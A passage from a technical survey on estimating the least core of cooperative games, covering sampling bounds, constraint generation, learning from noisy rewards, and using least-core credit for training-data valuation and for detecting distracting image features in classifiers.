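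Yan and Procaccia extended these results to the least core, for cases where the analyst can choose which groups to test. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the lowest possible limit on the deficits of all groups. If the least-core program includes only the sampled groups, it has fewer conditions to meet, so its minimum can't be higher than $\varepsilon^*$. The solution therefore keeps every sampled group's deficit within $\varepsilon^*$, even though the analyst doesn't know what $\varepsilon^*$ is. Their first theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-p$, that no more than a fraction $\delta$ of groups has a larger deficit than this:

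$$O\!\left(\frac{n+\log(1/p)}{\delta^2}\right)$$

The $O$ means "at most a constant times". For 100 players and $\delta=0.05$, $n/\delta^2$ is 40,000.

Their second theorem is meant for games with thousands of players, such as data points. It tolerates an extra deficit of $\alpha$ in each group, and the number of samples then grows only with the logarithm of $n$:

$$O\!\left(\frac{\tau^2\,(\log n+\log(1/p))}{\alpha^2\delta^2}\right)$$

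Here $\tau$ is the largest value of any group divided by the smallest. Yan and Procaccia say that $\tau$ is generally a constant, because a classifier that chooses among $m$ classes is right at least $1/m$ of the time, which makes $\tau$ at most $m$. But if the analyst subtracts the score that guessing would get, some groups may be worth almost nothing and $\tau$ can be very large. In Games A and B single players earn 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

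Balkanski and colleagues give the constants for a similar theorem about sharing costs. With $\tau=2$, $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and $p=0.05$, their formula requires about 23 million samples for 100 players and 42 million for 10,000. Having a hundred times as many players less than doubles the number of samples, but even 23 million is far too many if each sample means training a model. These are worst-case guarantees, and a smaller sample may work well in practice.

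Yan and Procaccia's third theorem is a negative result about approximating the nucleolus, which here means giving most groups within $\alpha$ of what the nucleolus would give them. For $\alpha<1/50$, $\delta<1/200$ and at least nine players, no deterministic method can do this with probability above 1/5 in every game unless it samples a number of groups at least proportional to $2^{n/3}$, which is about ten billion for 100 players. They add that the proof extends to randomized methods. The least core is easier because an allocation only has to avoid large deficits in most groups and doesn't have to match one particular allocation.

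Since the least core can contain many allocations, the analyst still needs a rule for choosing one. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) mentions a recent proposal, the entropic least core, which approaches the nucleolus as its temperature parameter falls. Judging by the negative theorem, a random sample of groups may not be enough to estimate the entropic least core at low temperatures.

### The groups a sample misses

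A guarantee for all but a fraction $\delta$ of groups doesn't specify which groups it leaves out. With 100 players, if every group is equally likely to be drawn, 96% of the samples have between 40 and 60 members. Only about one group in $10^{17}$ has ten members or fewer, yet small groups can most easily agree to leave.

Suppose 100 players earn 100 together, any smaller group that includes both player 1 and player 2 earns 10, and all other groups earn nothing. Under an equal split each player receives 1, so players 1 and 2 receive 2 between them but could earn 10 by leaving together. The equal split underpays only groups that include both of them and have fewer than ten members, and fewer than one group in $10^{19}$ fits that description. About a quarter of the sampled groups would include both players, but these groups would have about 50 members and receive about 50, so none would appear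 underpaid. The egalitarian least core calculated from such a sample would therefore be the equal split. Stable divisions exist, such as one that gives players 1 and 2 at least 5 each, but the sample gives no reason to look for them.

In this example, the analyst could have found the problem by testing all 4,950 pairs. But Balkanski and colleagues constructed cost-sharing games in which the overcharged group is large and almost impossible to find by random sampling. Suppose 100,000 players are split into ten blocks of 10,000. Each player adds 1 to a group's cost, except that one block never adds more than 5,500 in total. A random group contains about 5,000 members of that block and almost never reaches the cap, so the analyst can't tell from the samples which block is capped. The total cost is 95,500, so under any division some block pays at least 9,550. If that is the capped block, it pays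 74% more than it would alone. With more players, its payment can come arbitrarily close to double what it would pay alone.

These games have diminishing costs, so they always have a stable division. Random samples are therefore enough to find a division that satisfies most groups exactly, but they can't ensure that it satisfies every group, even approximately.

The guarantee applies to whatever source the samples come from, and Yan and Procaccia point out that the analyst can choose that source. An analyst who knows that only firms in the same city could leave together can sample only those groups. Balcan and colleagues suggest using groups that have formed in the past. If those groups all had at most two members, the resulting division would probably be stable against pairs. But past groups are a poor guide to which groups will form for the first time under a new division, because it may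 underpay players who were content with their old shares.

### Adding underpaid groups one at a time

An analyst can search for the groups that matter instead of drawing groups at random. *Optimal Sharing and Fair Cost Allocation of Community Energy Storage* (2020) describes this method, called constraint generation. The analyst solves the least-core program for a few groups, finds the group with the largest deficit under that solution, and adds it to the program. The analyst repeats these steps until no group has a deficit above the program's limit.

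The table shows this applied to Game B, starting with conditions for only single players and the grand coalition. If several solutions are possible, it uses the one with the smallest sum of squared shares.

| Round | Pairs in the program | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Division | Worst-treated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | Players 1 and 2, short by 23.3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 | (45, 45, 10) | Players 1 and 3, short by 25 |
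| 3 | 1 and 2; 1 and 3 | 0 | (70, 20, 10) | Players 2 and 3, short by 30 |
| 4 | All three | 10 | (50, 30, 20) | All three, short by 10 |

Unlike random sampling, this method also proves that its last division is in the least core. Leaving out conditions can never raise the minimum, so a solution of the smaller program that keeps every group within the limit must also be optimal for the full one.

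In this small game every pair ends up in the program, but in larger games most groups can be left out. At most $n$ groups are enough to determine the lowest limit, for the same reason that at most $n$ groups are enough to prove that a core is empty. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020), a study of electricity markets, reports that the method needs only a few coalition values in practice, even when many areas trade.

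The hard part is finding the worst-treated group. Lee and colleagues found that checking all 510 smaller groups within a group of nine players took little computation, but that checking every group was not worthwhile beyond that size. For larger groups, they solve one optimisation problem to find the worst-treated group and plan its projects at the same time, instead of solving a separate planning problem for every group.

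Some types of game have a fast search. *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* (2021) reports a search for weighted voting games that is fast if the players' votes are not very large numbers. The ellipsoid method, a general method for linear programs, can then find the least core without listing every group. For convex games, *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) proves that a related search finds the exact lowest limit in at most $2n-2$ rounds.

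If no fast search exists, the analyst can test random groups in each round, or ask a language model to suggest groups that may be underpaid. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* studies both. With random tests, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $n^2/\delta$, compared with $n/\delta^2$ for Yan and Procaccia's method. Ignoring constants, the first is smaller when $\delta$ is below $1/n$, so random testing suits an analyst who can neglect only a very small fraction of groups. The final check relies on the same random search, so it can miss the same rare groups.

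### Small corrections and trained networks

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* replaces the linear program with many small corrections. The simplest version uses a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ and checks one group at a time. If the group's deficit exceeds $\varepsilon$, each member's payoff rises by an equal share of the excess, and a second correction brings the total back to $v(N)$.

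For example, in Game B with a limit of 10, suppose the method starts from the equal split. Players 1 and 2 together receive 66.7 but need 80, so each gets another 6.7. Taking 4.4 from each of the three players then restores the total to 100 and gives (35.6, 35.6, 28.9). If the method keeps going through all the groups, the shares approach (50, 30, 20).

A second version corrects for a random batch of groups at once. The remaining deficits shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, so halving them takes 16 times as many steps. Both versions need a limit on deficits that some allocation can meet. A third version, Core Lagrangian, also finds the limit. It penalizes deficits above the limit, raises the limit when the penalty is large, and lowers it otherwise.

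The paper compares Core Lagrangian with Yan and Procaccia's sampled linear program on 2,500 voting games with 100 players each. Both methods had the same computing time, which allowed the linear program to use between 500 and 16,000 groups. The largest deficit was generally smaller with Core Lagrangian, but the linear program sometimes did better when a group needed about half of the votes to win.

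There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. First, it estimates the largest deficit from 50,000 sampled groups. If every group was equally likely to be drawn, a typical one held about half the votes, and almost none would have won in games that required 80% or more, so the estimate could miss the groups with a reason to leave. Second, computing a group's value in a voting game only requires adding up votes. When each value requires training a model, the number of groups tested matters more than the speed of later calculations.

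For that situation, *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (Wang, Yang and Jia, 2021) trained a neural network to predict the values of untested groups, then solved the least-core program using both measured and predicted values. In a test with 15 data points, which form 32,767 groups, about 500 measured values were enough for the predictions to significantly reduce the error in the shares. The paper also extended Yan and Procaccia's second theorem to this case, with an additional error that depends on how accurate the predictions are.

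A network can also predict the shares directly. In *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues trained networks on thousands of voting games whose least core they had already computed. Each network received the players' votes, divided by the number needed to win, and predicted each player's share of a prize of 1. The average error per player was 0.03 for networks trained for a fixed number of players, between 4 and 20, and 0.043 for a single network that handled games of different sizes. The errors for the Shapley value were smaller, at 0.019 and 0.022 respectively.

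The least core is harder to predict because it can jump. A small change in one player's votes usually has no effect, but it may change the shares completely if it turns a losing group into a winning one. The networks predicted poorly near such jumps. The network for games of different sizes was trained on games with up to ten players. It predicted shares about as well for larger games, but its estimates of the largest deficit became abruptly worse beyond eight players.

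A small average error doesn't guarantee small deficits, because errors can add up within a group. If the prize is 1 and five members of a group each receive 0.03 too little, the group is 0.15 short. But the predictions are almost instant, so a method that searches for underpaid groups could start from them.

### Random rewards

So far, testing a group has revealed its exact value, but rewards can also be random. A team that earns 50 on average may earn 20 one day and 80 the next. Researchers have studied cooperative games with random rewards since the 1970s and defined stability in several ways. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) describes a model in which each player receives a share of the expected reward and a separate share of the risk, which is the difference between the actual and expected rewards. A stricter definition, the robust core, requires a division to satisfy the groups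 with high probability once they see the actual rewards, but such a division may not exist.

Tran and colleagues study the expected core. If $\mu(S)$ is the average reward of group $S$, the expected core is the set of allocations that satisfy

$$x(N)=\mu(N),\qquad x(S)\ge\mu(S)\ \text{ for every group } S$$

The person dividing the reward knows $\mu(N)$ but has to learn about the other groups by trying them. In each round, they choose one group and see one random reward for it, but not what other groups would have earned. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback. Pantazis and colleagues had earlier assumed that the rewards of all groups were visible in every round. Their method needs at least one observation of every group, which would take about $2^n$ rounds with bandit feedback.

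Even an unlimited number of rounds isn't always enough. Suppose $\mu(S)=|S|$, so every player adds 1 on average to any group. Each player must receive at least 1 and the total to share is $n$, so the only stable allocation gives everyone exactly 1. If player 1 instead adds 1.001 on average and player 2 adds 0.999, the only stable allocation gives them exactly those amounts, so no allocation is stable in both games.

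With ordinary random variation, telling the two games apart takes about a million observations. More observations would settle this case, but for any number of observations, there is another game with a difference too small to detect. A method that always gave everyone 1 would be right only in the first game. Tran and colleagues proved that if the core is not full-dimensional, no method can guarantee a stable allocation with a probability above 80% from a finite number of samples.

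A core is full-dimensional if some stable allocation remains stable after any small enough change that keeps the total fixed. For three players, this means the core covers an area, as in Game A, rather than a line or a point. To prove the theorem, Tran and colleagues constructed pairs of games whose cores are flat, parallel and slightly apart. The average rewards in each pair are so similar that the two games are hard to tell apart from the samples. The researchers note that a full-dimensional core causes the same problem if it can be arbitrarily thin.

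They therefore assume that the game is strictly convex, meaning a player's marginal contribution rises by at least a fixed amount $\varsigma$ with each new member of the group. This makes the core full-dimensional. Game A is strictly convex with $\varsigma=10$, or 0.1 if the total reward is scaled to 1.

### Averaging the corners of the core

Every joining order in a convex game gives a corner of the core, so one order would be enough if the values were exact. With estimates, relying on a single order is risky, because the slightest error can push a corner outside the core. In Game A, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 50, 50). If the analyst underestimates player 1's solo reward by 1, player 1 receives −1 but could earn 0 alone.

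Tran and colleagues' algorithm, Common-Points-Picking, averages at least $n$ corners to get an allocation inside the core. With three players, three corners define a triangle, and a point well inside it stays inside when the corners move a little. Two corners define only a line segment. If the true corners both lie slightly to one side of the estimated ones, the true and estimated segments may not meet.

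The algorithm starts with $n$ joining orders. In each round and for each order, it tests the first player alone, then the first two players, and so on, and calculates what each player adds. Averaging these amounts over all rounds gives an estimate of each corner. After $t$ rounds, the true corner probably lies in a box around the estimate, with each share within

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(nt/p)}{t}}$$

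of its estimated value, where rewards are between 0 and 1 and $p$ is a small chance of error.

The stopping rule checks whether the boxes are small enough compared with the shape formed by the corners. For three players, the algorithm tests each corner by drawing a line through the other two estimates and moving it towards that corner by $2\sqrt3\,b$. The corner passes if its whole box lies beyond the moved line and at least three times the shift away from it. For $n$ players, the line becomes a hyperplane, the shift is $2\sqrt n\,b$, and the required distance is $n$ times the shift. When every corner passes, the algorithm stops and returns the average of the estimated corners. Tran and colleagues proved that this average lies inside the true shape, and therefore in the core, whenever the true corners are within their boxes.

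The choice of joining orders affects how long this takes. One option is to start with any order and add the $n-1$ orders made by swapping two neighbours in it. Another is to use the cyclic orders, in which the first player moves to the end each time. The table compares the two options in Game A, with the number of samples calculated from the stopping rule for $p=0.05$.

| Joining orders | Corners | Average | Smallest height of the triangle | Samples needed |
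|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and its neighbours | (0, 50, 50), (50, 0, 50), (0, 60, 40) | (16.7, 36.7, 46.7) | 11 | About 6 million |
| Cyclic | (0, 50, 50), (90, 0, 10), (40, 60, 0) | (43.3, 36.7, 20) | 45 | About 300,000 |

With neighbouring orders, Tran and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds a stable allocation with high probability after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^{15}\log(n/(p\varsigma))}{\varsigma^4}\right)$$

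samples in any strictly convex game. With cyclic orders, the bound falls to

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^{5}c^4\log(nc/(p\varsigma))}{\varsigma^4}\right)$$

but this requires a further assumption, that the width of the shape formed by the corners is at least $n\varsigma/c$ for some constant $c$. Tran and colleagues couldn't prove that $c$ is always small. In 20,000 random games for each of several sizes up to 1,000 players, it was mostly below 30.

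These bounds grow faster than their powers of $n$ alone, because $\varsigma$ must shrink as $n$ grows. If each marginal contribution rises by at least $\varsigma$ with every new member, the last player to join adds at least $(n-1)\varsigma$, and all the players together earn at least $\varsigma n(n-1)/2$. Since rewards can't exceed 1, $\varsigma$ is at most $2/(n(n-1))$, so $1/\varsigma^4$ grows at least as fast as $n^8$. In terms of $n$ alone, the bounds therefore grow at least as fast as $n^{23}$ and, for a fixed $c$, $n^{13}$. They are still polynomial but far too large to use for planning.

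Tran and colleagues also ran simulations with 2 to 10 players, using cyclic orders. The number of samples grew with $n$ in nearly the same way as in the second bound. In other simulations, where $\varsigma$ could be arbitrarily close to 0, the growth was still slower than exponential. This suggests that the algorithm can work without strict convexity, although games with up to ten players are too small to show much about large ones. Ten players form only 1,023 groups, so an analyst could test them all.

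Estimating the Shapley value may be more efficient. Tran and colleagues point out that in general this guarantees only an allocation near the core. But in a strictly convex game the Shapley value is well inside the core. When players join in random order, on average half of those outside a group $S$ arrive before any given member of $S$, and each raises that member's contribution by at least $\varsigma$. The Shapley value therefore gives every group at least $\varsigma|S|(n-|S|)/2$ more than its value, so an accurate enough estimate is also stable.

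Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, shows that averaging random joining orders produces such an estimate after about $32\ln(2n/p)/(n\varsigma^2)$ samples. In Game A this is about 5,000, compared with 300,000 for the cyclic orders. But the analyst has to know $\varsigma$ to decide when to stop, whereas the stopping rule in Common-Points-Picking uses only the samples. Nobody has established the smallest number of samples that any method would need, which Tran and colleagues leave as an open problem.

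### Exact and approximate stability

The impossibility theorem depends heavily on requiring exact stability. In the example with contributions of 1.001 and 0.999, giving everyone 1 leaves player 1 short by 0.001. The allocation is then unstable by definition, but it's hard to imagine anyone leaving over so little. The shortfalls in the proof's games can also be tiny, because the cores of those games can be as close together as the proof requires.

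If the analyst accepts deficits of up to $\varepsilon$, the impossibility no longer holds, and a division can be found from samples for every convex game, including $\mu(S)=|S|$. The Shapley value of a convex game is in the core, and averaging over random joining orders estimates it well enough to keep every group's deficit below $\varepsilon$ after about $n^3\ln(2n/p)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples. This doesn't require strict convexity or any knowledge of $\varsigma$. The argument doesn't extend to non-convex games, because their Shapley value may be far outside the core. For those games, the difficulty is again finding the underpaid groups among all possible groups.

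*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies how players should form groups, rather than how they should share a reward. A grouping is Nash stable if no player would gain by changing groups alone. The analyst must find one from a fixed set of past observations, which show what each group received in total but not what each member gained. The paper constructs two three-player games that produce the same observations but have different stable groupings. Any method must therefore fail in one of them, leaving some player able to gain at least 1/20 by moving, so tolerating gains smaller than that would not avoid the problem. More data of the same kind would not help either, whereas in Tran and colleagues' theorem more samples reduce the remaining error.

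## Credit for training data and input features

The value of a set of training data is the score of a model trained on it alone. Input features can be treated as players in two ways. The analyst can retrain the model with only some of the features, which measures how much each feature matters across a whole data set. Or the analyst can keep one trained model, hide part of a single input and see how the output changes, which explains one prediction.

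### Turning scores into values

Accuracy is the usual score, but it is a poor measure when one class is rare, because a model that always predicts the common class does well. When Wang and colleagues valued 200 groups of records from such a data set, they instead used the F1 score, which is high when a model finds the rare cases with few false alarms.

A ranking based on the core can also disappear if the analyst doesn't subtract the score of a model with no information. Suppose the values in Game A measure improvement over guessing, and guessing scores 50. The raw scores are then 50 for each single player, 100, 90 and 60 for the pairs, and 150 for all three players. If the analyst uses these raw scores, each player must receive at least 50, so the only stable division is an equal split. Each player's Shapley value rises by 16.7, so player 1 still ranks first under the Shapley value.

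For an image, the players are usually square patches. The value of a group of patches is the model's score for one class, such as "cat", when only those patches are visible. This score is normally a logit, the raw number the model later converts into a probability, and it can be negative.

A group's value depends on what replaces the hidden patches or numbers. *Seeing Through Distractions* used a fixed average colour for photographs, while Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, used black in a similar test. For tables of numbers, *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* took the missing values from other cases, chosen at random from the tenth with the lowest predictions. A group's value also depends on the class, since the same patch can support "dog" and count against "cat".

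### Removing the most valuable data

To test data values, analysts typically rank the training points by value, remove the top 5% at a time and retrain the model after each removal. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They also repeat the test starting with the lowest-ranked points, whose removal should lower accuracy only slightly, if at all.

In 2021, Yan and Procaccia ran this test with logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. They compared the least core with two ways of estimating the Shapley value, with leave-one-out credit and with random scores. The least core did best, although they had expected a test that removes individually ranked points to favour the Shapley value. Later results were mixed:

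| Source | Data | Training runs allowed | Better ranking of the top points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Procaccia | 200 synthetic points | 5,000 to 50,000 | Least core, clearly |
| Yan and Procaccia | 600 photographs of dogs and fish | 5,000 to 50,000 | Least core, slightly |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 synthetic points | 500 to 2,000 | Shapley value |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 photographs of faces | 2,500 | Shapley value |
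| *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* | House prices; diabetes | 50,000 | Least core |
| *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* | 1,000 human votes between chatbots' answers | 50,000 | Shapley value |
| Kera and colleagues | Yan and Procaccia's two tasks | 5,000 to 50,000 | Least core |

Kera and colleagues measured the average accuracy while they removed up to 35% of the data points. On the synthetic data, average accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower with their version of the least core than with the Shapley value. On the photographs, the difference was at most 0.6 percentage points.

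Part of the disagreement probably comes from how well each test estimated the Shapley value. In Yan and Procaccia's synthetic test, one Shapley method needed 2.17 million training runs to converge, more than 40 times the largest budget. With 600 photographs, 5,000 runs cover only eight complete joining orders. The tests therefore compare estimates made on a limited budget rather than the two rules themselves. But a small budget doesn't always favour the least core, since the Shapley value still did better when Wang and colleagues allowed even fewer runs on very similar synthetic data.

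The zero point may also have affected the chatbot result. The task was to learn a skill rating for each of 20 language models, and a group's value was 2 minus the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. Ratings that give both chatbots an even chance of winning have an error of about 0.69, so their value is already about 1.31. As in Game A, a constant this large can make least-core shares more equal than the data justify.

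A removal test can't show whether payments are stable, because it uses only the order of the scores and stability depends on their size. In Game B, the Shapley value and the least core rank the players in the same order, so they would do equally well in a removal test, even though the Shapley value leaves a larger deficit.

The test does limit how large a group's share can be. By the leave-one-out ceiling, if removing a group of points lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, that group can't receive more than 3 in any stable division. Checking stability requires comparing each group's share with its value. When Yan and Procaccia did this, their estimated Shapley values were not close to the approximate least core.

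### Noise and wrong labels

Yan and Procaccia also added random noise to part of a data set. As they increased the noise, the least core gave a larger share of the total credit to the clean part. In another test, they flipped 20% of the labels in a set of Enron emails, then corrected labels in order of the points' least-core scores, lowest first. The model improved faster than when they corrected labels at random, but they reported no comparison with the Shapley value.

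Kera and colleagues made that comparison with 489 emails and 5,000 training runs. They counted how many of the emails with flipped labels ranked in the lowest fifth.

| Ranking | Flipped labels found | Accuracy after checking 35% of the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 72.3% |
| Shapley value | 43% | 74.3% |
| Egalitarian least core | 27% | 74.1% |
| Entropic least core (described below) | 29% | 74.2% |

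The Shapley value found far more of the wrong labels, although this made almost no difference to the final accuracy. A wrong label tends to do harm whatever other data the model has, and an average detects that well. Kera and colleagues expect the least core to have an advantage when a player is harmful only in particular groups.

### Contextual distractors

*Seeing Through Distractions* calls such players contextual distractors. A feature or group of features $D$ is a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the complete input lowers the score by at least some amount $\gamma>0$:

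$$v(N)-v(N\setminus D)\le-\gamma$$

The same feature may raise the score when less of the input is visible.

Kera and colleagues illustrate this with a six-player game. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any group, and two distractors add 5 each. A group also earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. The useful players are therefore worth 100 by themselves, while all six together are worth only 50.

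| Player | Shapley value | Least core, solver's choice | Egalitarian least core | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest deficit | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

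A distractor removes the bonus only if it joins immediately after the four useful players, which happens in one of every 30 orders. Its Shapley value is therefore $5-60/30=3$, which makes it look mildly helpful.

In the least core, the useful players must receive at least $100-\varepsilon$ and the distractors at least $10-\varepsilon$. These amounts can add up to at most 50, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 30. When $\varepsilon = 30$, the useful players receive exactly 70 and the distractors share −20.

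The least core doesn't determine how the two distractors split the −20. The linear-programming software happened to return an allocation that gives one of them 5, which would make that distractor look helpful. The egalitarian least core gives both −10, but it also gives the useful players equal shares even though they add different amounts. The nucleolus gives each useful player what they add plus 7.5, which preserves the differences between them.

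### Why distractors receive less in the least core

*Seeing Through Distractions* proves a general version of this result. Treat $D$ as a single player and let $m$ be the number of other features. Let $r_j$ be the average amount that $D$ adds to groups of $j$ other features, so that $r_m=v(N)-v(N\setminus D)$. The Shapley value gives every group size the same weight:

$$\phi_D=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}r_j$$

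If $\varepsilon^*$ is the lowest possible limit on deficits, the other features receive at least $v(N\setminus D)-\varepsilon^*$ in the least core. This leaves $D$ with

$$x(D)\le v(N)-v(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon^*=r_m+\varepsilon^*$$

which is the leave-one-out ceiling with $\varepsilon^*$ added. Subtracting this from the Shapley value gives

$$\phi_D-x(D)\ge\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}(r_j-r_m)-\varepsilon^*$$

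The paper assumes that $r_j$ never rises as more of the input becomes visible, so no term in the sum is negative. The Shapley value then always gives $D$ more credit if the average fall in its contribution is larger than $\varepsilon^*$. When $\varepsilon^*$ is large, for example because many features overlap, the theorem may guarantee nothing.

In the six-player game, the pair of distractors adds 10 to any group of zero to three useful players and −50 to the group of all four. If the pair is treated as one player, its Shapley value is the average over these five group sizes, −2. The least core gives the pair at most $-50+30=-20$, which is at least 18 lower. If the distractors are treated as separate players, their Shapley values add up to 6. An analyst can therefore also detect the harm in this game with the Shapley value, but only by already knowing which players to group together.

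### The red marker test

To test the theory on images, *Seeing Through Distractions* trained classifiers to recognise dogs, cats and birds. Every dog image, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images had a red marker, so the classifiers could learn to associate the marker with dogs. The players were 64 patches of each image, and the value was the score for "cat".

The paper examined 100 marked cat images for each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. For ResNet-50, the marker raised the cat score by 0.35 on average when little evidence of a cat was visible, perhaps because it ruled out a bird. When the evidence was strong, the marker lowered the score by 0.37.

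Patches mostly covered by the marker had an average Shapley value of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.42 for ViT-B/16, while their least-core scores averaged 0.04 and −0.22. However, the images were selected so that the marker helped at first and then did harm, which is when the theory predicts a gap.

Kera and colleagues repeated the test on 100 marked cat images without selecting them in this way. They deleted the marker's patches from each complete image to see whether the marker had lowered the cat score. These are the numbers of images in which each rule gave the marker negative credit:

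| Rule | Marker lowered the score (74 images) | Marker did not lower it (26 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 28 | 3 |
| Entropic least core | 57 | 10 |

The least core identified about twice as many harmful markers, but it also more often gave negative credit to markers that had not harmed the complete image.

These experiments don't test the theorem's inequality directly, because the proof depends on the group of all patches except the marker's, which the samples almost certainly left out. They estimated the least core from 6,400 random groups that included each patch with a probability of one half, so the lower credit must have come from images that were only about half visible.

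The least core gives the marker little credit, and an averaging rule can do the same if it puts more weight on large groups. *Seeing Through Distractions* tested versions of the Banzhaf value that include each of the other patches with a chosen probability. For ResNet-50, the marker received 0.46 more than in the least core when the probability was 20%, but 0.15 less when it was 80%.

### Fires, flags and other natural distractors

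The paper then looked for distractors in ordinary photographs, using Salient ImageNet, a data set that identifies the regions a classifier relies on. The paper kept only regions that most human annotators judged not part of the main object. A region also had to raise the correct class's score on average when the rest of the image gave weak evidence and lower it when the evidence was strong. This left 354 cases for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16.

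In a photograph of a stove, the fire was the distractor. Making it visible lowered the stove score of one group of other patches from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value gave the fire a credit of 3.60, while the egalitarian least core gave it 0.85 and put more emphasis on the stove's frame. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's credit was 3.76 under the Shapley value and 1.77 under the least core.

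The averages follow the same pattern. As a comparison, the paper used randomly placed regions that affected the prediction but didn't switch from helpful to harmful.

| Classifier and regions | Average Shapley credit | Average least-core credit | Cases with higher Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
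| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, random regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The least core gave the random regions slightly more credit, so it doesn't simply lower every region's score. But it still gave the distractors positive credit on average, so a reader who saw only the least-core scores would usually conclude that the fire or flag had helped. The paper notes that the results describe the selected cases rather than ImageNet as a whole, and that the two sets of regions may differ in other ways because they were chosen by different methods.

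### Harm that a sample misses

With 49 or 64 patches, the analyst has to work from a sample of groups. Kera and colleagues studied how sampling affects the credit in 60 artificial games. Each game had 10 or 14 players, some useful, some neutral and some distractors. They scored each rule on how well it separated the distractors from the other players, with a score of 1 meaning that every distractor ranked below all the others.

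| Rule | All groups | 10% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Least core, solver's choice | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Egalitarian least core | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Entropic least core | 1.00 | 0.86 |

All three versions of the least core still identified the useful players almost perfectly from the 10% sample, scoring at least 0.98. Useful players raise the value of nearly every group, so almost any sample reveals them, whereas a distractor's harm may appear in only a few groups. In another set of games with 18 players, only one of the 262,142 groups revealed the bonus that the distractors destroyed. The egalitarian least core's score for finding distractors fell from 1.00 with all the groups to about 0.10 with a tenth of them.

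The method used to compute the least core can also hide harm. Core Lagrangian, described in the previous section, allows only non-negative shares, so it cannot give a distractor negative credit.

### The entropic least core

Kera and colleagues propose the entropic least core as a quicker way to get close to the nucleolus. It is the allocation that minimises a smoothed version of the largest deficit:

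$$\varepsilon_\eta(x)=\eta\,\log\sum_{S}\exp\!\left(\frac{v(S)-x(S)}{\eta}\right)$$

The sum runs over every group except $N$ and the empty group, and $\eta>0$ is the temperature. A high temperature lets many groups affect the result, while a low one makes it depend mainly on the groups with the largest deficits. With only two groups, whose deficits are 10 and 8, the formula gives 16.0 at a temperature of 10 and 10.1 at a temperature of 1. For $n$ players, the smoothed value exceeds the largest deficit by at most $\eta\log(2^n-2)$.

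At each temperature, exactly one allocation minimises the formula, so the analyst doesn't need a rule for choosing among several. As the temperature falls, this allocation approaches the nucleolus.

The algorithm starts from an equal split and adjusts the shares in small steps. In each step, it gives underpaid groups more weight, raises the shares of players who belong to heavily weighted groups, and lowers everyone's share by the same amount to keep the total fixed. It repeats this at nine successively lower temperatures.

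For a data set with 13 features, the algorithm took about 1 second, compared with 45 seconds for a sequence of linear programs that finds the exact nucleolus. With 16 features it took 5 seconds instead of 36 minutes, and the 36 minutes excludes the half of the runs that reached a one-hour limit. These times don't include computing the groups' values. The algorithm can run on a sample of groups, but detecting rare harm reliably requires the value of every group, and computing all of them is impossible for an image with 64 patches.

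### Whether less credit is a better explanation

The Shapley value and the least core measure different things about the fire in the stove photograph. The fire raises the stove score on average across many partly hidden versions of the image, and its Shapley value of 3.60 is a correct measure of this. Its lower least-core credit fits better with the fact that the stove is easy to recognise without the fire. *Seeing Through Distractions* accepts that a feature can really help in small groups of features, and that a rule focused on nearly complete images may miss this effect.

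Most of the evidence shows only that the least core gives distractors less credit. The least core is a better explanation only if less credit is correct, and the photographs provide no independent measure of the correct amount. In the artificial games the harm is known, but Kera and colleagues designed the games so that the harm appears in rare, valuable groups, where averages are least informative. Neither paper tested whether people understand a classifier better after seeing one set of scores or the other.

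An analyst who already suspects that a region lowers the score of the complete image can check more simply by hiding it and running the model again. The least core is more useful when nobody knows which features to hide together. In the six-player game, removing either distractor alone lowers the total from 50 to 45, so each appears helpful, but removing both raises the total to 100. The least core detects this without the analyst having to specify which players to pair, provided that the analyst has the value of the group of four useful players.

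A large gap between the two scores could also serve as a warning. For ResNet-50, the Shapley value was higher for 82.5% of the distractors but only 33.1% of the random regions. An analyst could plot how much each region with a large gap adds as the evidence from the rest of the image gets stronger. Such a plot can show changes that a single number cannot. In the stove photograph, the fire raises the score when the other evidence is weak and lowers it when that evidence is stronger.

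## Payment to creators and partners who can withdraw

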